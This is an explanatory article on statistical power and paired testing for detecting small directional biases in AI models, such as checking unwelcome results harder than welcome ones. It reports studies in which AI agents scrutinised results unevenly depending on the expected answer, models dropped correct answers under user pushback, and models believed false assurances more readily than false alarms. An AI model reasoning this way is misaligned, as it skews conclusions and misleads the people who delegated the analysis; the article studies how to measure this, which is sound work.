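# Statistical power and paired analysis for small directional differences in AI model behaviour

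## What a flipped pair measures

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. Paired analysis compares two measurements of the same case, instead of comparing one group of cases with another. Researchers need both when they suspect that an AI model's behaviour leans slightly in one direction. The lean considered here is in how hard a model checks results. When models read studies, review code or analyse data for people, they may check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. They would then catch more of the errors in unwelcome findings and miss more of the errors in welcome ones, so their conclusions would drift one way even if every check was sound.

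The difference is often only a few percentage points. A model also gives different answers when it receives the same prompt twice, so a difference that small can appear by chance.

The standard test is the flipped pair, two versions of one case that are identical except for a reversed outcome. For example, one version of a report says that a blood-pressure drug lowered the risk of stroke in a trial of 600 patients. The other describes the same patients and methods but says the drug raised the risk by the same amount. A researcher gives the model each version separately and records how hard it checks the report. The quality of the trial cannot explain a difference in checking, because it is the same in both versions. An "unwelcome" result is one that conflicts with, for example, the user's stated hope or the model's own prior expectation, and the term implies nothing about feelings. The researcher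 has to specify which conflict is being tested before running the test.

### The human experiments

Psychologists developed this design to study people. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, credits the earliest rigorous version to Michael Mahoney, who in 1977 gave specialists in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript. The manuscript tested whether outside rewards affect a person's own motivation, a hypothesis that could conflict with the specialists' approach. All five versions described the same method and differed only in results and discussion. The specialists rated the method more highly, and were more willing to accept the paper, when the results supported their views. The manuscript also contained a typing error that Mahoney had not planted, and reviewers whose version had undesirable results were significantly more likely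 to notice it. This is arguably better evidence about scrutiny than the ratings are, because a reviewer can give a low rating out of displeasure alone but has to read closely to find a mistake.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, made the design famous. They recruited 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. One study compared murder rates between states, and the other compared rates within states before and after a change in the law. Half the students read that the comparison between states supported deterrence, and the other half read the same two studies with the results swapped. Each method therefore appeared with each result, so averaging over the students separates the effect of the result from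 the effect of the method. The students rated how well the researchers had done each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that agreed with them and −1.6 to the other, while opponents gave −0.3 to the study on their side and −2.1 to the other. One supporter praised the careful selection of states when the comparison favoured deterrence, and another found "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when it did not.

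Later experiments measured this checking directly. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and worked harder to refute them. Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students that a medical test had or had not found a risky (and fictitious) enzyme. MacCoun reports that students who got the bad result were more than twice as likely to test themselves again. Retests are a good model for what follows because an observer can count them.

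MacCoun cautions that the biases are often subtle and small, and that the evidence constrains what people can conclude. Human results also don't automatically carry over to language models. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the materials from four political experiments, without assigning the models personas, and found no strong match between the models' pattern of answers and the human one. Whether a given model checks unevenly therefore needs to be measured separately.

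### Flipped pairs put to models

Models suit the design better than people do. A person who has read a study will recognise its mirror image, so Mahoney had to compare different reviewers. A model that keeps no memory between requests can judge both versions of the same case, and the researcher can subtract one response from the other. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) states that such tests should query the same evaluator with both inputs, hold the declared conditions constant, and keep an identifier that links the two results.

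*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) comes close to applying this test to scrutiny itself. Yang gave four AI agents (models that can write and run code) synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The records called the exposure alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. Yang had already asked each model to compare claims two at a time, and all four judged alcohol a likely cause and vaccination the least likely. The records contained a real harmful effect, so the correct analysis gave an expected answer for alcohol and an unexpected one for the vaccine. After first fitting that analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.08 further commands under the alcohol label and 4.48 under the vaccine label. The other three agents also ran more commands under the vaccine label, though the difference was very small for GPT-5.6 Sol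 (4.98 for alcohol and 5.18 for the vaccine).

Because this comparison swaps the label and keeps the numbers, it leaves open the innocent explanation that an agent may have reasons to handle vaccine records differently whatever they show. Yang therefore built a second set of records in which the exposure had no effect. In this set, the correct analysis gave the unexpected answer for alcohol, and three of the four agents ran the extra commands on the alcohol records instead. A fixed habit about vaccines would not reverse in this way. But the reversed differences vary in size. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.65 and 1.52 commands, and a difference of 0.13 can't establish a direction without an estimate of how much such averages vary.

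Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the paired method to politics, using 1,350 pairs of prompts across nine types of task and 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from two opposing political sides, for instance an argument for the Democratic and for the Republican position on healthcare. Because the pairs flip the political side of the request rather than the result of a study, the two answers should differ in content, and a grader has to judge whether they are equally helpful. The grader was a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Some disagreement came from the standard each grader applied. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that Claude marked down because one side's answer was more persuasive or clearer, although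 both were helpful. Graders have less room to disagree about whether an agent reran an analysis when a log records it.

### The scrutiny gap and the flip rate

A scrutiny measure is anything a researcher can score from a response that shows how hard the model checked: a rerun, a count of commands, a list of objections to the method. For pair number *i*, let U*ᵢ* be the score on the unwelcome version and W*ᵢ* the score on the welcome one. With *n* pairs, the scrutiny gap is

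gap = [(U₁ − W₁) + (U₂ − W₂) + … + (U*ₙ* − W*ₙ*)] / *n*

The gap equals the average score on the unwelcome versions minus the average on the welcome versions. A positive gap means the model checked unwelcome results more than welcome ones.

Many studies report a flip rate instead, the share of pairs in which the two versions received different decisions. For a yes-or-no measure the relation between the two is simple. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which the model checked only the unwelcome version, and *c* the share in which it checked only the welcome one. Then

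gap = *b* − *c*, and flip rate = *b* + *c*.

The flip rate does not measure how one-sided the changes are. If *b* and *c* are both 17%, the flip rate is 34% and the gap is zero. If *b* is 5% and *c* is zero, the flip rate is only 5%, but every change goes the same way.

Anthropic's political score also omits the direction of any difference. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the document that accompanies the test's code, the grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", and the score counts only the pairs where it favours "similarly helpful". Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. The score would be the same whether the other 5% of pairs all favoured one party or split evenly.

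Research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user, has the same problem. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that when a user disputes an answer, a flip rate counts corrected mistakes together with abandoned right answers. They measure each effect as a difference from a matched control, the same conversation without the user's objection. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, use a signed measure for models that audit computer code with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes gave a false assurance that a safety check was present, and others gave a false alarm that it was missing. Across seven models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. The models also disputed the false alarms far more often. Flip rates worked poorly in this study because prompt changes that did not affect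 the content produced similar rates.

### A running example

The calculations use an invented example. An agent reviews research reports and reruns the analysis in some of them. It does so for 52.5% of reports with unwelcome results and 47.5% of those with welcome results, so the scrutiny gap is 5 percentage points, or 0.05.

The agent's rerun probability, *p*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, so some reports almost never prompt a rerun and others almost always do. For a given case, the decision varies from run to run, where a run is one sampled response to one prompt. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and zero when the decision is certain. Averaged over an even spread of *p*, the variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The example uses 1/6 for each side of the pair, which is a close approximation since the two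 average rerun probabilities are only slightly off 50%.

The outcome also matters more in some cases than in others. A pair's true gap is the average gap we would find if we repeated that pair endlessly. True gaps vary between pairs with a variance of 0.010, or a standard deviation of 0.10, so a typical pair lies about 10 points above or below the average of 5. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, roughly three pairs in ten have a gap in the opposite direction to the average. Some pairs come from the same template, which is a scenario or wording that yields several pairs, such as one drug trial with the drug and the disease swapped out. Pairs from the same template tend to resemble each other. Differences between templates account for 0.006 of the variance, and differences within templates account for the other 0.004.

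The researcher scores twelve scrutiny measures on every response, of which the rerun is one.

Suppose the researcher now tests 400 pairs with one run on each version. On average the decisions will fall like this:

| | Reruns welcome version | Does not rerun welcome version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns unwelcome version | 131 | 79 | 210 |
| Does not rerun unwelcome version | 59 | 131 | 190 |
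| Total | 190 | 210 | 400 |

The 79 and 59 pairs are discordant, meaning their two versions received different decisions. The difference between these counts is 20 of 400 pairs, which is the 5-point gap. Their sum is 138 pairs, a flip rate of 34.5%. Two runs on the same unchanged prompt disagree about 33.3% of the time here (the instability floor), so an agent unaffected by the outcome would still have a flip rate of about 33.3%. The flip rate alone therefore shows a rise of little more than one point, and it doesn't show which way the decisions shifted.

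### Standard error, p-value and power

If the researcher repeated the whole study with fresh pairs and fresh runs, the measured gap would come out differently each time. The standard error is the typical distance between such a measured gap and the true average. In the example, the difference within a single pair has a variance of 1/6 + 1/6 + 0.010, or about 0.343: one sixth for each response, plus the variation in the true gap. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.029, or 2.9 points. (This treats the 400 pairs as unrelated; shared templates make the real figure larger.)

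The p-value is the probability that a study like this one would find an average gap at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the one it found, if the true average gap were zero. A measured gap of 5 points is 1.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. This does not mean there is a 9% chance that the agent is even-handed, because the calculation assumes that the true gap is zero and so cannot tell us how probable that is.

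Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a significance level they set beforehand, usually 0.05. This level is the rate of false alarms they accept. At 0.05, when no gap exists, researchers will find a significant gap in about five studies out of a hundred. With a standard error of 2.9 points, a gap has to exceed 5.7 points to be significant at this level, so the gap of 5 points is not significant.

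This result does not show that the agent checks evenly. The 95% confidence interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.7 to 10.7 points, so it includes both zero and a gap twice the size of the one measured. Huang and Zhang report an effect whose interval includes zero as unresolved rather than absent. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* prescribes the verdict "inconclusive" when a protocol fails to separate a signal from ordinary variation.

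Power is the probability, before a study is run, that it will detect a true gap of a given size. If the true gap is 5 points and the standard error is 2.9, the measured gap will reach significance in the expected direction about 40% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and 400 pairs with one run on each version are far too few for that.

### Why a gap need not be a fault

An implausible result can deserve more checking. Suppose a type of study reports a positive finding for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If half the claims that people test are true, a positive finding is wrong about 6% of the time. If only 2% are true, it is wrong about 75% of the time, even though the method is the same. An agent with time for one rerun should therefore use it on the improbable claim. Yang accepts that an analyst who uses prior knowledge may reach a better answer. The remaining objection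 is that the person who delegated the work may have wanted to know what these data show, and may not know what the agent expected to find.

A stricter standard for one conclusion can also be justified when wrongly accepting it would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. MacCoun gives a rule from decision theory, which is to accept a claim when its probability exceeds *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *c*₁ is the harm of accepting a false claim and *c*₂ the harm of rejecting a true one. If wrongly declaring a drug safe is nine times as bad as wrongly declaring it dangerous, a report that it is safe needs a probability above 90%, and therefore more checking. MacCoun adds that the rule covers only the decision to accept or reject, and doesn't justify treating the same data as stronger or weaker evidence depending on which conclusion they support. Prudence could explain why some students retested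 themselves, but not why they also rated the disease as less serious and more common than the other students did.

A significant scrutiny gap therefore shows that the outcome changed the model's checking, but not whether that change was justified. Researchers can narrow that question by writing pairs whose two outcomes are about equally plausible and equally harmful to get wrong. Neither a difference in plausibility nor a difference in harm would then explain a gap.

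## Sampling noise as a separate source of error

The standard error of 2.9 points in the running example combines two kinds of variation. Reports differ from one another, so a different set of 400 pairs would have a somewhat different average gap. The agent's decisions also differ from run to run, so testing the same 400 pairs again would give a different gap. A researcher who knows how much each kind contributes can tell whether to write more pairs or run the existing ones more often.

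### Splitting the variance

Suppose the researcher picks one pair at random and runs each version once. Let *D* be the score on the unwelcome version minus the score on the welcome one, which for a rerun is 1, 0 or −1. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of *D* into two terms:

Var(*D*) = variance of the true gap between pairs + average variance of *D* within a pair

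Sampling noise is the variance within a pair, which is the variance *D* would have if the researcher repeated that pair endlessly. If the agent reruns the analysis with probability *u* on the unwelcome version and *w* on the welcome one, and the runs are independent, this variance equals *u*(1 − *u*) + *w*(1 − *w*).

In the example, true gaps contribute 0.010 of the total variance, and sampling noise contributes the other 0.333, or 97%.

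If the researcher makes *K* runs on each version and averages the scores, the sampling noise falls to 0.333/*K*. The 0.010 does not fall, because another run on a pair gives no information about the pairs that the researcher never sampled. With *n* pairs,

standard error = √[(0.010 + 0.333/*K*) / *n*]

| Runs on each version | Variance between pairs | Sampling noise | Standard error with 400 pairs |
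|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 1.0 point |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0 | 0.5 points |

(These figures still treat the pairs as unrelated.)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) does the same calculation for a single average score, such as accuracy on a test. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the sampling noise is 1/6, so unlimited runs remove only two thirds of the variance. They remove 97% for the scrutiny gap because the scores are paired. A report that almost always prompts a rerun does so in both versions, so most of the variation between reports cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

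Pairing and repeated runs therefore work best together. If the agent received unrelated reports in the two groups, the variance of a difference would be 0.500, of which 0.167 would come from differences between reports. With one run on each version, pairing lowers the variance only from 0.500 to 0.343. With unlimited runs, pairing lowers it from 0.167 to 0.010. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar pattern for comparisons between two models on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. The standard error is about 6 points with neither method, 4 points with either one alone, and 1 to 2 points with both.

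Treating repeated runs as separate pairs understates the standard error. A researcher with 400 pairs and 100 runs on each version has 40,000 differences. Analysing these as 40,000 separate pairs would give a standard error of 0.3 points, when the correct figure is 0.6. Miller warns against this because several answers to one question are not independent draws. Error bars based only on the spread between reruns also understate the error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents. The published intervals, which reflected only the variation between reruns of those tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. No pair remained separate once the intervals also covered the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model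 to its tools.

### How large the noise is in practice

The 97% in the running example is an assumption, but Wang's measurements suggest it is reasonable. Wang divides total noise into prediction noise (the sampling noise described above) and data noise, which comes from testing one set of questions instead of another, and computes all three for pairs of models across many benchmarks, using millions of answers to individual questions.

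Wang estimated prediction noise by taking the variance between a model's answers to the same question, averaging it over questions, and adding the results for the two models. Data noise is harder to estimate, because the difference between the two models' average answers to a question still contains some sampling noise. This noise inflates the variance of the differences across questions. In the running example with five runs on each version, the variance of the observed differences across pairs would be 0.077, nearly eight times the true 0.010. The researcher can correct for this by estimating the leftover sampling noise from the same runs and subtracting it from the observed variance. Without this correction, Wang's estimates from five runs per question had a relative error of about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce it to an acceptable level.

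Wang found that paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error from data noise there was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint, and the standard error from data noise was about one sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per issue would make the two equal and let a researcher detect differences about a quarter as large as one answer per issue allows. The ratio is also about one sixth in the running example, where the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.58.

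Wang's data all concern whether answers were correct, and they compare two models on one prompt. A flipped pair compares one model on two prompts, but the same algebra applies. A single model would probably treat two nearly identical prompts even more alike than two models treat one prompt, which would make sampling noise still more dominant, but a researcher should check this in a pilot with several runs per prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also decomposes the variance of benchmark results, using statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty.

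### The instability floor

For yes-or-no decisions, the instability floor shows sampling noise more directly. It measures how many decisions flip when the same case is rerun unchanged. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it for AI agents that make clinical decisions. Audits of such agents often change a patient's race or insurance status and report how many decisions flip.

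The researchers wrote 16 synthetic patient cases, some clear and some borderline. For each case the agent went through triage, ordering tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation, and they recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. They ran each case ten times with an identical prompt. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so the study had 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 374 of them, which gives an instability floor of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

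The floor varied widely around its average, depending on the decision. It was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the whole floor came from the other 21.

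Testing five more models on the same cases brought the range to 2.5–23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, were at opposite ends of that range. None of size, vendor or hosting predicted the floor, so a researcher cannot reuse a figure from a similar model. A handful of cases is also not enough to measure the floor, since an earlier attempt with four cases had given 13.6% for the main model.

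A small pilot in the same study shows how easily the floor can pass for a finding. With one run per condition on four cases, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of 24 decisions. Resubmitting the original description flipped 5 of 24. (The researchers later found that they had reworded one prompt in the original condition, which affected both counts, and they draw no conclusion about bias from them.)

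The average floor of the two versions of a pair equals the sampling noise in the difference *D*. Two runs on a prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single run. Averaging this over the two versions gives *u*(1 − *u*) + *w*(1 − *w*), the sampling noise in *D*. In the running example, the floor is 33.3% and the sampling noise is therefore 0.333. By this measure, the invented agent is noisier than all six clinical models. With a floor of 8.7% and the same variation in true gaps, the standard error for 400 pairs would be 1.6 points instead of 2.9.

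### Why a flip count misses a small gap

Bellibatlu and colleagues show in a few lines of algebra that, for small effects, it is almost useless to compare the flip rate for flipped pairs with the instability floor and treat any excess as the effect of the outcome.

With one run on each version, a pair is discordant if the agent reruns the analysis on the unwelcome version only, which has probability *u*(1 − *w*), or on the welcome version only, which has probability *w*(1 − *u*). The expected flip rate is the sum:

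flip rate = *u*(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *u*) = *u* + *w* − 2*uw*

The floors of the two versions are 2*u*(1 − *u*) and 2*w*(1 − *w*), and their average is

average floor = *u* + *w* − *u*² − *w*²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves *u*² + *w*² − 2*uw*, which is (*u* − *w*)². Therefore

flip rate = average floor + (*u* − *w*)²

The outcome's effect on the pair, *u* − *w*, enters the flip rate only as a square, which makes a small effect much smaller and removes its sign. If *u* is 0.55 and *w* is 0.45, the floor is 49.5% and the flip rate is 50.5%, so a 10-point effect adds only one point.

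If every pair in the running example had a true gap of 5 points, the flip rate would rise by 0.05², or 0.25 points, from 33.3% to about 33.6%. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a flip rate near one third is 2.4 points, almost ten times the rise. Even if the researcher knew the floor exactly, detecting this rise with 80% power would take about 280,000 pairs, more than 250 times as many as the signed gap requires.

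The true gaps in the example also vary between pairs, with a variance of 0.010. The average of (*u* − *w*)² over all pairs is the square of the average gap plus this variance, or 0.0025 + 0.010. This explains the flip rate of about 34.5% in the table of 400 pairs. Four fifths of the rise comes from the variation between pairs and would remain if the average gap were zero.

Measuring the floor on only one version can lead to a worse mistake, because the flip rate differs from that floor by (*u* − *w*)(1 − 2*w*), which can be negative. Suppose the agent reruns 80% of the time on the welcome version and 90% on the unwelcome one. The floor on the welcome version is 32% and the flip rate is 26%, so the pair appears more stable than an unchanged prompt even though the outcome changes the agent's rerun rate by 10 percentage points.

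Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness. They recommend testing direction with a signed paired test, which is valid with only one run on each version. Measuring the floor is still useful because it shows how much noise the signed test has to overcome.

### Setting the temperature to zero

An obvious remedy for run-to-run variation is to turn it off. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

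Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and so changes the quantity under study. Suppose the decision to rerun depends on a single token. An agent that normally reruns 10% of the time on welcome results and 15% on unwelcome ones would never rerun at temperature 0, so its 5-point gap would disappear. An agent that normally reruns 48% of the time on welcome results and 53% on unwelcome ones would, at temperature 0, never rerun on the former and always rerun on the latter, so its 5-point gap would grow to 100 points.

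Temperature 0 can also turn sampling noise into variation between cases, which more runs cannot reduce. In Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4 because every probability becomes either 0 or 1. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

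For flipped pairs, the case against temperature 0 is less clear-cut. If a single token decided each rerun in the running example, the two versions would receive different decisions at temperature 0 only when their probabilities fell on opposite sides of one half. That would happen in about 9% of pairs, 7% in the expected direction and 2% in the other. The gap would still be 5 points, and the variance of a difference would fall from 0.343 to 0.087, about the same as with four runs at the normal temperature. But the gap stays at 5 points only because the example spreads the rerun probabilities evenly. Further runs at temperature 0 would also not reduce the variance below 0.087, whereas at the normal temperature they bring it down towards 0.010. Agents also rarely decide in a single token. Messing notes that over a long chain of reasoning, always taking the most probable token can commit the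 model to early choices that do not reflect the broader range of its answers.

Setting the temperature to 0 may not make a model give the same answer every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried it on the four models they could run on their own computer. The rate of disagreement between repeated runs fell to zero for three of them and from 23.8% to 2.7% for Phi-3 Mini. When they tested gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0 through a commercial service, repeated runs disagreed in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3%. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini produced different text about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, though different text need not mean a different decision.

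*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to the way servers group requests, drawing on work by Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference is enough to change which one ranks first. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested this explanation on 55 prompts whose scores had changed under different batch conditions. At temperature 0, ordinary serving software changed the label on 22 of them, while software that makes each result independent of the batch changed none. Researchers who run their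 own models can use such software, but customers of a hosted service generally cannot choose it.

Majority voting, in which the researcher takes the most common of several decisions, has the same drawback as temperature 0. With five runs per vote, it removed 39% of the floor in the clinical study, but it measures an agent that votes, and the deployed agent may not vote. Averaging the runs instead leaves the expected gap unchanged. When one token settles the decision and the service provides its probability, Miller recommends using that probability as the score, which eliminates sampling noise. If users will run the agent at temperature 0, the researcher should test it at that temperature.

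### Errors made by the grader

The analysis so far assumes that the scores are correct. That is reasonable for reruns because they appear in a log. Other measures of scrutiny, such as whether a response raises a serious objection to the method, need a grader, usually another model or a set of text-matching rules.

When real changes are rare, grading errors can outnumber them. Kadadekar examined whether small models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests when a server processed the same prompt in batches of different sizes. An automatic scorer's labels changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be genuine. The other 73% were scoring artefacts, such as cases where the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. This correction relies on a single reviewer, whose judgements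 would have to be badly wrong for the original figure to be right.

Some grading error is random. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models grade the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the most consistent grader, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Random error of this kind makes a real gap look smaller. For a yes-or-no measure, a grader's sensitivity is the share of real checks that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of responses without a check that it correctly scores as having none. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, restates the classical result that if both are the same on the two sides of a comparison, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity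 of 0.95, which gives a factor of 0.85. If such a grader scored the reruns in the running example, the 5-point gap would shrink to 4.25 points. The grader's mistakes would also add noise, raising the standard error for 400 pairs from 2.9 to 3.1 points, and power would fall from about 40% to 28%.

Researchers can manage this by using a larger sample to restore the lost power and dividing the measured gap by 0.85 to recover its true size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the sensitivity and specificity needed for this correction from responses that people have labelled. A grader that is too generous by the same amount to both versions does not change the gap, because the extra cancels.

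### Graders that respond to the outcome

A grader can also make different errors on the two versions. Suppose the agent writes in a more critical tone about unwelcome results without checking them more carefully, and the grader mistakes the tone for checking. Part of the measured scrutiny gap would then come from the grader's errors.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact expression for the distortion. For one version, let *p* be the true rate of checking, α the share of unchecked responses that the grader wrongly counts as checked, and β the share of real checks that it misses. The grader then overstates the rate by

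*b* = α(1 − *p*) − β*p*

and the measured gap differs from the true gap by *b* on the unwelcome version minus *b* on the welcome one. Take an agent that checks exactly half the reports on each side, and a grader that misses no real checks but wrongly credits 15% of unchecked responses to unwelcome results and 5% of those to welcome ones. The distortion is 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 5 points. The researcher would find the whole gap of the running example in an agent that has none. More pairs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* makes the same point about testing more tasks, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, puts it as "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

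Crayton's data show that a grader can score well overall and still make more errors under some prompts than others. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then received follow-up prompts that were neutral or applied pressure. An automatic scorer recorded whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found that a prompt expressing certainty about the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points, while a separate rater found a rise of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The separate rater was itself a language model, so the 7-point difference shows that the two disagree unevenly across prompts but does not prove which is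 right.

Li's evidence has a firmer reference point, because software tests can establish whether a coding agent succeeded. Li compared 20 pairs of agent versions using three model graders, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons the grader's errors detectably differed between the versions. Eight times, a grader's interval indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, one grader reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored. Li points out that uneven errors matter most when the true difference is small, as it is with a scrutiny gap of a few points.

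Correcting for these errors with labels from only one side of the comparison can make the comparison less accurate. When Li applied error rates measured on the old version of an agent to the new one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. By the same logic, a researcher who has validated a grader only on welcome reports knows little about its errors on unwelcome ones.

Giving the grader tools to check the facts does not necessarily help either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two graders that inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false note saying that an expert had found the work faulty, and it gave the migration a failing grade despite what it had confirmed. Graders may therefore have the same bias that the researcher is trying to measure in the agent.

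Using several graders helps only to the extent that their biases differ. Messing studied how much results depend on measurement choices, such as the grader and the wording of its instructions. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between graders about particular responses for another 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Larger samples made the problem worse. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the usual 95% interval from a single grader and prompt contained the right value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, because the interval had tightened around that one grader's average.

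These percentages apply to average scores and would probably be smaller for a scrutiny gap, since a grader's general severity cancels within pairs. Graders would still differ in how much the outcome sways them. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who uses one grader on 10,000 pairs would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points, when the real uncertainty is 2.1 points. The nominal 95% interval would then contain the true gap only about 42% of the time. Averaging over three graders would reduce the 2 points to about 1.2, but would not reduce any bias that all three share.

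To detect a shared bias, the researcher has to compare the grader with a trusted rater on both versions of the same cases, as Crayton recommends. This comparison also needs a large sample. Crayton's 300 matched cases estimated the scorer's distortion only to within about 6 points either way, which is wider than the gap in the running example. Hiding the outcome from the grader takes less effort where possible, but a response usually reveals which result the agent was reading about.

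## Within-pair tests of direction

Even when every score is accurate, a gap of a few points may be due to chance. All the tests below start by subtracting the welcome score from the unwelcome score within each pair.

### What subtraction removes

Miller derives the benefit of this step for two models that answer the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model reading two versions of a report. If *u* and *w* are the agent's rerun probabilities on the unwelcome and welcome versions, then with *n* pairs

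variance of the gap (paired) = variance of the gap (unpaired) − 2 Cov(*u*, *w*) / *n*

Cov(*u*, *w*) is the covariance, which measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. Subtracting one probability from the other removes this shared variation.

In the running example, 2 Cov(*u*, *w*) is 0.157. The table gives the variance of the difference before division by *n*.

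| Runs on each version | Unrelated reports | Flipped pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.343 | 31% |
| 20 | 0.183 | 0.027 | 85% |

Pairing subtracts the same 0.157 in both rows. With one run, most of the variance is sampling noise, which pairing cannot touch, so the saving looks modest. With 20 runs most of the noise has gone, and the same 0.157 is nearly everything that remains. When both scores are equally variable, the percentage saved equals the correlation between them, here 0.31 for single runs and 0.85 for averages of 20. Miller recommends reporting this correlation alongside the difference. (Miller's own illustration, with a correlation of 0.5, puts the saving at one third, but the formula gives one half.)

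Pairing and repeated runs therefore reduce variance more in combination than their separate effects would predict. Together they leave a variance of 0.027, whereas compounding their separate reductions of 31% and 63% would leave 0.126.

### Two null hypotheses

The assumption of no effect behind a p-value is called the null hypothesis. For flipped pairs, "no effect" can mean two different things.

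The sharp null is that the outcome makes no difference in any of the tested pairs. For a yes-or-no measure, this means *uᵢ* = *wᵢ* for every pair *i* from 1 to *n*. For a count or a rating, it means scores on the two versions of each pair have the same probability distribution.

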